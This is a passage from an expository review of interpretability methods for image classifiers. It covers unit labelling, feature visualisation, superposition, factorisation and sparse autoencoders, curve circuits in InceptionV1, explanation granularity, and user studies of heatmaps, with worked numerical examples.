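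These labels can still be wrong or uninformative. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that many methods look only at the images with the highest activations, even though those activations may be no more than average if the unit has no clear function. To test a label, it constructs new images that show the proposed concept and checks whether the unit responds. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the field developed these tools without a rigorous theory. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), more than 146 of the 2,048 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 got the label "dog". Even if all of those labels are correct, they don't show how the units differ.

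### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Describing units with pictures can preserve differences that a single phrase would hide. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network also known as InceptionV1, has several units for floppy ears, which differ in how droopy and how long the ears are. Pictures can also show familiar patterns that have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

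Photographs that activate a unit strongly are the obvious pictures to use, but they contain many things at once. If every one of them shows a dog on grass, the unit might respond to either. Feature visualisation makes a new picture instead. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains, the computer starts from random noise and calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation. It shifts all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for the image *I* that maximises

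*a*(*I*) − *λR*(*I*),

where *a* is the activation, *R* is a penalty for unnatural images and *λ* sets its strength. Everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation or lowered the penalty.

Without the penalty, the result is mostly noise with fine repeating patterns, which activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Common remedies are to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to shift, rotate and rescale the image a little before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. A stronger remedy is to use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which details came from the network and which from the second model. Montavon and colleagues, who use the same technique to picture whole classes, warn that if the second model fits its training photographs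 too closely, it could hide the classifier's mistakes.

A single picture can also mislead. For one InceptionV1 unit, the method produced what looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. *Feature Visualization* then added a term that rewards differences between several pictures of the same unit. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

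There are also doubts about the method as a whole. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that ordinary networks process these pictures very differently from natural images, which limits what the pictures can explain about how the networks process photographs. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, add that people often cannot recognise anything in the pictures, and propose a version of the method that produces clearer ones. It seems safest to treat a visualisation as a guess about the unit and check it against photographs, as with the spoon.

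### Training each filter to detect one part

These methods examine a network after training, when a unit may already respond to several different things. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) point out that one late filter in an ordinary network may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat. To try to prevent this, they changed the training so that each filter in a late layer would respond to a single part of a single kind of object.

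A filter's activations form an *n* by *n* grid, and the part could appear at any position, so the method compares the grid with *n*² templates, one for each position. Each template peaks at its own position and falls off with distance. On an 8 by 8 grid, the values are proportional to 1 at the peak, 0.5 one step away, 0 at two steps, −0.5 at three and −1 beyond that. Another template, which is negative everywhere, represents images without the part.

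For each image, the network finds the filter's strongest cell, picks the template that peaks there, multiplies the grid by that template and replaces negative results with zero. On the 8 by 8 grid, this removes all activity except at the peak and its immediate neighbours. During training, which requires no part labels, an extra term lowers the error when a filter matches one of the peaked templates on images of its own category and the negative template on all other images. A filter's category is the one that activates it most.

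Zhang and colleagues applied this to four network designs and 37 animal categories, and found that the filters matched object parts much better than those of ordinary networks. They expected that accuracy might fall slightly. They left out residual networks such as ResNet-50 because their shortcuts usually mix the patterns of different filters.

The training rewards a filter for activating in one place and for one category, but not for responding to anything with a name, so people still have to recognise the result as a part. It also discourages useful general detectors. A fur detector would break both rules, because dogs and cats both have fur and it covers most of the animal. The method makes single units easier to describe by restricting what they can represent, which is reasonable only if parts are what the classifier needs.

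### More patterns than units

Ordinary training imposes no such restriction, and some of the resulting units are hard to describe. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers ruled out the possibility that it was detecting a subtle feature common to all three, because its visualisations showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. Units like this are called polysemantic.

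The usual explanation for units that respond to unrelated patterns is superposition, the encoding of more patterns than a layer has units. Suppose a layer with two units encodes a dog's ear as (1, 0), a teapot's spout as (0, 1) and a car wheel as (1, 1). Unit 1 responds to both ears and wheels, but the two activations together identify the pattern. An ear and a spout appearing together would also produce (1, 1) and be confused with a wheel. If that almost never happens, the network can encode three patterns in two units with few errors.

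Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, no single unit detects cars. The information about cars is spread across several units that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already detected cars separately, this mixing was not just a failure to tell cars and dogs apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that it frees units for other uses.

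If patterns are spread out like this, the natural variables are directions, meaning weighted combinations of units. In the example, an ear is the direction (1, 0) and a wheel is (1, 1). TCAV, the concept test described earlier, also works with directions, but somebody has to choose the concept first. Other methods look for directions without a concept chosen in advance.

### Finding directions by factorisation

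Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start with the images that a network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, and cut out pieces of them. They run each piece through part of the network and average each channel over the grid. This gives a table *A* with one row per piece and one column per unit. The method then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to *A*. In the notation of Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*,

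*A* ≈ *ZD*ᵀ, with no negative numbers in *Z* or *D*.

Each column of *D*, the dictionary, is a direction. Each row of *Z* holds the codes for one piece, which measure how much of each direction that piece contains. Non-negative matrix factorisation adjusts *D* and *Z* to make the squared differences between *A* and *ZD*ᵀ as small as possible.

Take a layer with four units, the last of which stays at 0, and two directions, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0):

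| Piece of photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Code for direction 1 | Code for direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ear against snow | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 2 is active in all three pieces, so its top images would be a confusing mix of ears and snow, but the codes separate the two. Because none of the values can be negative, directions can only add to each other, and each piece of a photograph is a sum of the patterns present in it. CRAFT shows what a direction stands for by displaying the pieces with the highest codes for it.

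In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. Using CRAFT, they found that the two most influential directions matched dirt and ski pants, which are common in photographs of people shovelling. This explains the mistake in familiar terms, though the words "dirt" and "ski pants" came from people looking at the image pieces. Fel and colleagues warn that a concept can make sense to people even if the model doesn't use it, so they separately measure how much each direction affects the output.

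### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT usually produces a short list of directions for one class or set of images. A sparse autoencoder produces a long list that is meant to cover everything a layer responds to. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes the activations *x* at one position as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ,

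where *b* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is a direction and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the amount of it. Training reduces two quantities at once: the error of the reconstruction, and the sum of the amounts multiplied by a chosen penalty. The penalty pushes most amounts to zero, so that only a few directions are active for any input. Gorton used between two and eight times as many directions as there were units, which makes room for the extra patterns that superposition would pack into a layer.

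The network has units that respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split one of these units mainly into three directions, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When she raised the penalty, the direction that responded to both shrank and the other two grew. This suggests that the shared direction was a flaw in the autoencoder. It also shows that the list of directions depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, as it does in CRAFT, where the researcher chooses how many directions to look for.

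Colin and colleagues prefer factorisation for convolutional networks. The network replaces negative activations with zero, but an autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries, which no input could produce on their own. Training an autoencoder is also more sensitive to its settings than factorisation is. However, an autoencoder can reveal patterns that nobody was studying. Gorton, for example, found directions for curves at orientations for which earlier researchers had found no unit. She presents these as examples and does not claim a general trend.

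### How far directions are from single units

If the directions turned out to lie very close to single units, all this extra work would be unnecessary. Colin and colleagues measure the distance with an index of axis alignment. For a direction *d* in a layer with *p* units, it is

*H*(*d*) = (√*p* − ‖*d*‖₁/‖*d*‖₂) / (√*p* − 1).

Here ‖*d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and ‖*d*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four units, √*p* is 2 and the denominator is 1:

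| Direction | Sum of entries | Root of summed squares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 2 − 1.41 = 0.59 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A direction made up of a single unit scores 1, and one that uses all units equally scores 0. The directions CRAFT found averaged 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16, an older convolutional network, so most are far from being single units.

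Colin and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign of more superposition in ResNet-50. That is plausible, but the index does not measure superposition directly. For example, the directions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both score 0.59, even though they share no units and there are fewer patterns than units.

The evidence that the directions are useful is better. The directions Colin and colleagues tested affected the class score at least as much as the matching units did, and people found the directions' patterns easier to recognise. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' rotation experiment, in which random mixtures of units were worse variables than the units themselves, because these directions are mixtures fitted to the activations rather than chosen at random.

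### Reading an algorithm from the weights

A list of a layer's units or directions describes what the layer detects but not how. To explain how, Olah and colleagues study circuits, which are sets of units or directions together with the weights that connect them. If people understand what two units respond to, they can investigate what the weight between them does.

The main example is a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in its own orientation. These units get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an early detector to a later one. If the two have the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, and the weights around it are small and negative or zero. For early detectors in the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

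In a smaller, 3 by 3 grid, suppose the weights are +1 at the top middle, middle left and middle right, which form an arch, and −1 in the other six cells. If the early detector has an activation of 1 in only the three arch cells, the total is 3. If it is active down the middle column instead, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which the network replaces with zero. People can read the weights as a procedure that adds points for short curves lined up along an arch and subtracts points for activity elsewhere.

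The units behave as this reading predicts. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) drew artificial curves, some of which raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image pieces by hand without seeing a unit's activations, and the pieces that activated it strongly were reliably curves.

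Strong activations are rare, and many of the weaker ones came from pieces in which he had seen no curve. Pieces with curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation. Some of the rest contained faint curves that he had missed, but "curve detector" is still a slightly idealised description. Barely visible changes to a curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

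A more demanding test of an explanation is to rebuild the mechanism from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. Its curve units responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because a wrong one would probably have produced units that behave differently. The explanation does not account for every weight, and Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of many of the smaller ones.

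Circuits can also involve features that people would recognise. InceptionV1 has one set of units for dog heads that face left and another for heads that face right. Each set suppresses the other, and a later unit responds to both. Olah and colleagues had thought the network might simply detect a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

### The case for internal variables

Supporters of this work often make the stronger claim that only an explanation in internal variables can show how a network works. They argue that understanding how a network works means knowing how it computes. Methods that compare images with outputs cannot provide this knowledge, they say, because these methods show only what the output is sensitive to, and networks with the same sensitivities can compute their outputs in different ways.

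*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review mainly about transformers, states the first premise. That premise holds for occlusion, heatmaps and the texture experiments. Covering the dog's face with a grey square can show that the face matters, but the result would be the same whether the network has separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads or one unit for a jumble of parts.

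The second premise is also true, at least in a limited sense. Zhou and colleagues' rotated AlexNet can give exactly the same outputs as the original if its next layer first undoes the rotation. But many differences in computation affect behaviour. For example, a network that detects the parts of a dog's face in any arrangement should still classify a picture as a dog when the eyes and snout are swapped, while a network that checks their arrangement should not. Testing both networks on that picture could therefore distinguish them without inspecting their weights.

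The best argument for studying a network only through its responses to images is that most users have no reason to care about an internal difference unless it changes an output, and if it does, some image will reveal it. But someone has to think of that image. Nobody can try every possible photograph, and the weights can suggest which ones to try. The weights also support predictions that images alone do not. Olah and colleagues argue that a person who understands a circuit should be able to say what will happen if somebody edits its weights.

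The third premise depends partly on what "understanding" means. Montavon and colleagues distinguish mechanistic understanding, which covers a model's inner workings, from functional understanding, which describes its behaviour from the outside, and they aim for functional understanding alone. The word "only" in the stronger claim is right for mechanistic understanding, almost by definition, but wrong for many everyday questions about a single output. For example, covering the snow may be enough to tell the breeder whether it affected the label.

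### The case against unmapped variables

The opposing claim is that internal variables explain nothing until somebody connects them to things people recognise. Montavon and colleagues' definition of an interpretation supports this claim, though they do not argue it. They require the result to be something people can make sense of, which includes images and texts but excludes abstract spaces of numbers. A layer's activations form such an abstract space.

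Mechanistic researchers largely agree that this mapping is necessary. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compares an unexamined network to computer code in which variables such as "is_curve" and "is_dog" have question marks where their definitions should be. He says that the weights "can only be understood if we understand the neurons". The two sides differ on what is left to explain after the mapping. A picture of the class and a heatmap of the decision may be enough for Montavon and colleagues' purposes, but Olah treats the mapping as a first step towards understanding the weights.

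An explanation stated in the network's own variables still gives the engineer some knowledge of how the network works. She can see from the toy network's numbers that switching off channel 2 would raise the husky score from 2 to 3, whatever channel 2 responds to. This could help her repair a fault. But she cannot tell from looking at a new photograph whether channel 2 will be active.

The strongest practical objection to the mechanistic programme seems to be that every step depends on labelling the units correctly. Suppose somebody labels a unit "dog's ear" when it also responds to car wheels, and then reads a circuit as "ear plus fur makes dog". The reading is wrong for a car with a fur-covered seat, and the error carries over into every later circuit that uses the unit. Polysemantic units compound the difficulty. Olah and colleagues note that if two connected units have five meanings each,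 the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Better directions could reduce this problem, and Gorton's results are encouraging for early layers. But curves are unusually easy to study because researchers can draw as many as they like and vary one property at a time, which is much harder with dog heads or ski pants. Olah and colleagues accept that statements about circuits cover far less than a whole model's behaviour, and hope that enough of them will eventually explain the whole together. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists a high-level understanding of InceptionV1 as future work, more than ten years after the network appeared.

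## How fine an explanation is

An explanation can use terms the breeder knows and still be too coarse or too fine to help her. "The network relied on the dog" leaves out nearly everything she wants to know, while a list of ten thousand hairs would be too detailed to use. Researchers call an explanation's level of detail its granularity, but they use the word for at least three different things.

Spatial grain is the size of the pieces an explanation divides the picture into, which can be single pixels, regions, parts or whole objects. Class grain is the breadth of the category being explained, so "why husky?" is finer than "why dog?". The size of an explanation is the number of items a person must take in, such as patches on a heatmap or concepts in a list. These properties can vary independently. For example, an explanation for the broad question "why dog?" can be a heatmap with a separate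 value for every pixel, while an explanation for the narrow question "why husky?" can be one patch on an ear.

### Pixels and cells

Integrated Gradients gives a value to every pixel, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gets 50,176 values. Grad-CAM computes its map of the same photograph from the activations of a late layer. In ResNet-50 that layer has 7 by 7 cells, so the map contains only 49 values. Software draws each value over 32 by 32 pixels and usually smooths the edges between cells, which makes the map look finer than it is.

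A cell's activation also depends on more than the 1,024 pixels underneath it. A 3 by 3 filter on the 7 by 7 grid combines a cell with its eight neighbours, which covers 96 by 96 pixels. A second such filter extends the area to 160 by 160, and the earlier layers extend it further. The activation of a bright cell over the husky's ear could therefore come partly from the snow beside the head.

In occlusion, the researcher chooses how fine the explanation is. Samek and colleagues moved a 32-by-32-pixel square across the image in steps of 16 pixels, giving 13 positions in each direction and 169 values in all. They compared the resulting maps with those from Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. In the simplest version, units receive shares in proportion to what they contributed, so a unit that supplied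 3 out of a total of 4 receives three quarters.

The occlusion maps showed rough regions. LRP gives every pixel a value, but its high values tended to cover whole features. Integrated Gradients produced a fine mixture of pixels that counted as evidence for or against the class. When Samek and colleagues removed the top 10% of these pixels from a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, most of the prediction score disappeared, yet the picture looked almost intact.

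### Shapes as the unit

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue in *MorphoSHAP* that the choice of unit deserves as much attention as the method that assigns values to the units. Single pixels mean little, and regular squares ignore the boundaries of objects, so MorphoSHAP divides the picture into shapes.

The method finds shapes from brightness. For any brightness level, the pixels darker than that level form connected patches, and so do the remaining pixels. The method collects these patches across levels and fills their holes. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested one inside the other, so they form a tree. To limit their number, the method sorts the shapes by area and drops any that overlaps by more than 50% with those it has already kept. Raising this limit to 90% improved one measure of accuracy from 0.875 to 0.902 but more than doubled the computing time.

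Each remaining shape gets one of eight size labels, from under 1% of the image to at least 50%, and a geometric label such as "circle", "elongated" or "complex". MorphoSHAP then estimates how much each shape contributes to the class score, using the Shapley value, the rule from economics that averages over the orders in which inputs could change. For shape *i* among *M* shapes, it is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ_T *p*(*T*) [*S*(*T* and *i* visible) − *S*(*T* visible)], with *p*(*T*) = |*T*|! (*M* − |*T*| − 1)! / *M*!,

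where *T* runs over every set of other shapes, |*T*| is the number of shapes in the set, and grey replaces the shapes that are not visible.

Suppose a photograph has two shapes, an ear and a patch of snow. The classifier's score for "husky" is 0 with both hidden, 2 with only the ear visible, 1 with only the snow visible and 4 with both visible. The ear adds 2 if it appears first and 3 if it appears second, so its value is the average, 2.5. The snow adds 1 or 2, so its value is 1.5, and the two values add up to 4. With 20 shapes there would be about a million combinations, so MorphoSHAP tries a sample of 1,024 and estimates the values from those.

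The result can be a heatmap or a sentence, such as one saying that a large complex structure and a small circular one support the prediction. For the breeder this seems only a partial improvement, because a "small triangular structure" could be an ear or the corner of a fence. The shapes also depend on brightness, so a white ear in front of snow might merge with the snow. Labels can be wrong too. On a set of traffic signs, which have standardised shapes, the method found and correctly named about 74%. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that it may work less well when a network relies on fine texture, as it easily could with fur.

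In a test of the explanations on ImageNet photographs, 43 people saw a heatmap next to a version of each photograph that showed only the most important region. They chose the object from four classes or answered "not sure". The visible area was the same for every method. Participants were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, compared with 91.7% for Grad-CAM and 81.6% to 85.6% for two methods that use other kinds of region. Differences in decision time were not statistically significant.

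Participants then saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all the heatmaps, and picked the clearest and most accurate explanation. They chose MorphoSHAP 60.1% of the time and Grad-CAM 15.2%. They had been told to avoid highlighted regions that were too broad to be informative, which probably helped MorphoSHAP because its outlines are sharp. The object-naming task has a different weakness, because someone may recognise a dog from its ear and still have no idea what the network would do with another picture. The tasks also used heatmaps alone, so they provide no evidence about the shape names, the most distinctive part of the method.

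### Joining parts to wholes

A heatmap of parts doesn't show how the parts make up a larger concept. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, address this by training two sparse autoencoders, the extra networks that break activations into a few active directions. One works on small patches of the image and the other on the network's summary of the whole image. A table of weights, which they call a bridge, connects them:

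*g*ᵢ ≈ max(0, *b*ᵢ + Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ *l*ⱼ).

Here *g*ᵢ is the amount of whole-image direction *i*, *l*ⱼ is the average amount of patch direction *j* over the image, *b*ᵢ is a constant, and the weights *C*ᵢⱼ cannot be negative. Suppose "street" has a weight of 0.5 for "car" and 2 for "crosswalk", with *b* = 0. If the average amount is 0.4 for "car" and 0.3 for "crosswalk", then "car" contributes 0.2 and "crosswalk" contributes 0.6, so "crosswalk" is the main local reason for "street".

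Training first fits the autoencoders separately, because otherwise the bridge would be fitted to directions that were still changing. It then fits the bridge, and finally alternates between refining the patch directions and refining the bridge. A penalty pushes about 99.5% of the bridge's weights to zero, which still leaves each whole-image direction linked to roughly 41 patch directions on average.

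To check the links, Benou and Riklin Raviv used photographs with labelled parts, such as the head, wing and tail of a bird. About 90% of the bridge's links between categories and parts were correct, and it found 89% of the true links. When they counted how often directions occur together instead, 83% of the links were correct and 63% of the true ones were found. These figures come from CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text. On a second transformer, the bridge's figures fell to 73% and 75%. The method could in principle apply to a convolutional network, with the cells of a late layer as patches and their average as the summary, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

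Thirty-two people took part in two surveys. In one, they saw the name of a whole-image concept alongside highlighted regions from a linked patch direction, and judged whether the regions showed a valid part of that concept. They accepted links from the bridge more often than links from co-occurrence. But each method supplied only ten links, and the concepts differed between methods, so some of the gap may come from which concepts were randomly drawn.

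A direction that responds to number plates can end up with the broader label "car" if the naming method uses whole images, so Benou and Riklin Raviv match names to patches instead. In the other survey, participants preferred these names to those of an existing whole-image method. In an automatic test on 40 known parts, the patch-based method named 45% of the parts correctly and gave the whole object's name for 20%. The whole-image method named 37.5% correctly and gave the whole object's name for 27.5%.

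Explaining a whole by its parts also assumes that the network can detect the parts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues question this assumption in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations. The median concept scored 7.6% out of a possible 100%, while the median scene class in a trained scene network scored 37.5%. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than the bathroom. The comparison favours the scenes, because a whole network had learned to recognise them while each concept got only a linear classifier. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a network always recognises a scene by first recognising the objects in it.

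### "Why husky?" and "why dog?"

Changing the class in the question can change the heatmap even if the photograph and the spatial grain stay the same. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort such questions using their Reference-Frame by Granularity scheme. The reference frame is either a class on its own or a contrast with an alternative, as in Miller's question about the spider and the beetle. The granularity is either a single class or a group of classes. A person can ask "why husky?", "why dog?", "why husky and not shih-tzu?", "why husky and not another dog?" or "why dog and not cat?".

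An existing heatmap method can answer all of these if it explains a different score. For a group, Elisha and colleagues add up the scores of its classes, and for a contrast they subtract one score from another. Suppose the toy network also has a class for shih-tzu, with a weight of 3 for channel 1 and −3 for channel 2. The photograph's shih-tzu score is then 0, and Grad-CAM gives these values before it removes negative ones:

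| Question | Score explained | Top left | Each bottom cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | husky | 3 | −1/2 |
| Why dog? | husky + shih-tzu | 6 | −2 |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | husky − shih-tzu | 0 | 1 |

The top-left cell supports both breeds equally, so it drops out of the contrast. The bottom cells are evidence against both breeds, but weaker evidence against the husky, so they are the whole reason for choosing husky over shih-tzu. Someone who expected an answer about breeds but got the ordinary husky map would look at the wrong part of the picture. This is why Elisha and colleagues keep negative values in contrastive maps, where evidence against a class can be informative.

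They propose four measures of how well a map answers its question. The simplest to calculate is the Pointwise Group Score, for questions like "why dog?". It blacks out the most important 10% of the pixels according to the map, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step it calculates

average drop = (1/*n*) Σₖ [*p*ₖ(before) − *p*ₖ(after)],

where *n* is the number of classes in the group and *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*. The score is the area under the curve of these drops.

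Suppose a group has five dog classes, and the network gives husky a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. If blacking out 10% of the pixels lowers husky to 0.40 and leaves the others unchanged, the average drop is 0.30/5 = 0.06. If blacking out half the image lowers all five to zero, the average drop is 0.90/5 = 0.18. A map that ranks the pixels well gets a higher score because it produces large drops with fewer pixels blacked out.

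Elisha and colleagues used two convolutional networks and two transformers. They count ten heatmap methods, five for each kind of network, but Iterated Integrated Attributions appears in both sets. That method, which three of the researchers helped to develop, came first on all four measures. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its Pointwise Group Score was 46.17, compared with 42.58 for Grad-CAM and 27.64 for Integrated Gradients. The five methods ranked in the same order for all four kinds of question, so these results give little reason to switch methods when the question changes.

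The scores are hard to interpret. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, and every group has at least five classes, so the average drop in the formula can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. A score of 46 is too high to be that percentage. The calculation may have added up the drops instead of averaging them, in which case comparing methods on one measure would still make sense.

Comparing scores across different measures is riskier because each measure has its own formula and range. Elisha and colleagues conclude from higher scores on the two group measures that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the difference could come from how the measures are calculated. The experiments also involved no people, so the scores are not evidence that these are the questions people want answered. The case for that rests on arguments like Miller's and seems a good one.

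### How much a person has to take in

Samek and colleagues suggest measuring the amount of information in a heatmap by the size of its image file. They saved the maps as JPEGs, a format that needs fewer bytes for smooth pictures than for busy ones, and averaged the sizes in bytes:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 698 | 694 |
| LRP | 1,828 | 2,928 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5,795 | 5,978 |

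They reason that a person is more likely to understand a map with a smaller file size, and they call occlusion the most "interpretable" (their quotation marks) of the three. They find Integrated Gradients, in which every pixel carries information, clearly overwhelming. They did not check this ranking with people.

File size is a poor measure of how well people understand a map, although it probably does capture visual clutter, which can make a map harder to read. A blank grey rectangle would have the smallest file but explain nothing. An ordinary photograph of a dog takes far more bytes than most of these heatmaps, yet people recognise it at a glance because they already know what dogs look like. File size also depends on settings, because occlusion with a smaller square would produce a more detailed map and probably a larger file. At best, file size is useful for comparing maps that convey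 the same thing.

The number of concepts in an explanation more closely reflects what a person has to do to use it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and gave them either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images per class. Each concept explanation was a weighted sum of concepts for each of four scene classes. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph, and the four class scores updated as they did so.

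| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Network's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in the photograph that participants ticked. For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the class that scored highest based on a participant's ticks matched the network's prediction. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

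When there were more concepts, people took longer and missed more, perhaps because they hurried. They spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept when there were 8, but 1.4 seconds when there were 32. Yet the last column barely changed, and the extra concepts may have made up for the extra mistakes. The concept explanations did only slightly better than the example images, which took less time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts, based mostly on what participants said they preferred. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each matched the network, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% picked 64. No one did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, so the experiment doesn't show whether or at what point performance would break down.

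The limit also applies to the concepts in one explanation, not to the whole vocabulary, which can be large even when each explanation is short. Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast the limit with the 1,197 concepts in Network Dissection, but that method gives each unit a single label, so nobody has to consider all 1,197 at once.

### What experts chose

Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella let people choose directly between finer and coarser explanations in *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (2023). They showed software engineering researchers ten handwritten 5s that a convolutional network had mistaken for other digits. Each 5 came with three explanations. The first was a pixel heatmap from Integrated Gradients. The second was a region heatmap from LIME, which hides regions at random and fits a weighted sum to the network's responses. The third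 was three numbers describing the whole digit, measuring how bold it was, how much it slanted and how broken its line was. The 29 participants selected every explanation that seemed a plausible reason for the mistake, or none.

Participants selected the pixel heatmap in 30% of their answers, the whole-digit features in 24% and the region heatmap in 22%. They selected nothing in 37%. The most popular choice also varied from digit to digit. For one image, 23 people chose the pixel heatmap and 5 chose the whole-digit features, apparently because the highlighted pixels made the top of the 5 look like a 9. For another image, 12 people chose the whole-digit features and 2 chose the pixel heatmap.

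These results are evidence against using file size as a guide, since the finest maps were the most popular. But each digit image in this collection has only 784 pixels (28 by 28), and the highlighted ones can form a stroke that people recognise. The same method might do much worse on a photograph with 50,176 pixels. The explanations also differed in more than how fine they were, since the three feature values come from the image alone and would be the same for any network. Because participants judged only whether an explanation was plausible, an expert could have selected one that had nothing to do with the actual error.

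Zohdinasab and colleagues ran a similar survey on film reviews that a text classifier had misclassified. Participants selected Integrated Gradients in 66% of their answers and selected nothing in only 13%. The method's units in that task are words, which usually mean something to a reader on their own, unlike pixels. This may explain part of the difference between the two surveys' results, although the networks and the kinds of mistake also differed.

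## How much of the classifier's behaviour an explanation covers

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the label "husky" on one photograph. A class-level explanation accounts for every image the network labels "husky", and a global explanation accounts for its behaviour on all images and classes. The engineers in Zohdinasab and colleagues' survey judged local explanations, each of a single mistake. Even a perfect explanation of why a network misread one handwritten 5 might not apply to the next 5.

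Most pixel-level methods are local, so it is easy to assume that fine explanations cover little and broad ones must be coarse. But coverage and grain can vary independently:

| | Fine | Coarse |
|---|---|---|
| Local | An Integrated Gradients map with 50,176 values for one photograph | "It labelled this photograph 'husky' because of the snow" |
| Global | A weight for every pixel and class, in a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels | "It goes mainly by texture" |

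Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, where a single explanation can be detailed and still cover every image. The classifier applies the same weights to every image, so one map of those weights per class fully explains its predictions. In a convolutional network, the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels differs from one image to the next, so each image needs its own map.

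### When one accurate explanation misleads

Suppose a heatmap marks the husky's face, and the network is still confident in its label when everything except the face is hidden. The heatmap is accurate, but the network might classify the dog equally well from its tail and hind legs. In that case, hiding the face would not change the label, although the breeder would probably conclude from the heatmap that it would.

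Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens. They divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and looked for small groups of patches that were enough for VGGNet, a convolutional network, to recognise the image. A group *N* counts as sufficient if

*p*(*N* visible, the rest black) ≥ 0.9 × *p*(whole image),

where *p* is the probability of the predicted class, and if removing any one patch would break this condition. There are far too many combinations to try them all. The widest search therefore started from the 15 most promising patches on a heatmap, added one patch at a time, and kept the 15 best combinations at each step.

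For about 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer, at most a fifth of the image, were enough. The search found only one sufficient region in 79% of photographs, two in 15%, three in 2% and four in 1%, when regions could not share patches. When any two regions could share one patch, 31% of photographs had two to five sufficient regions.

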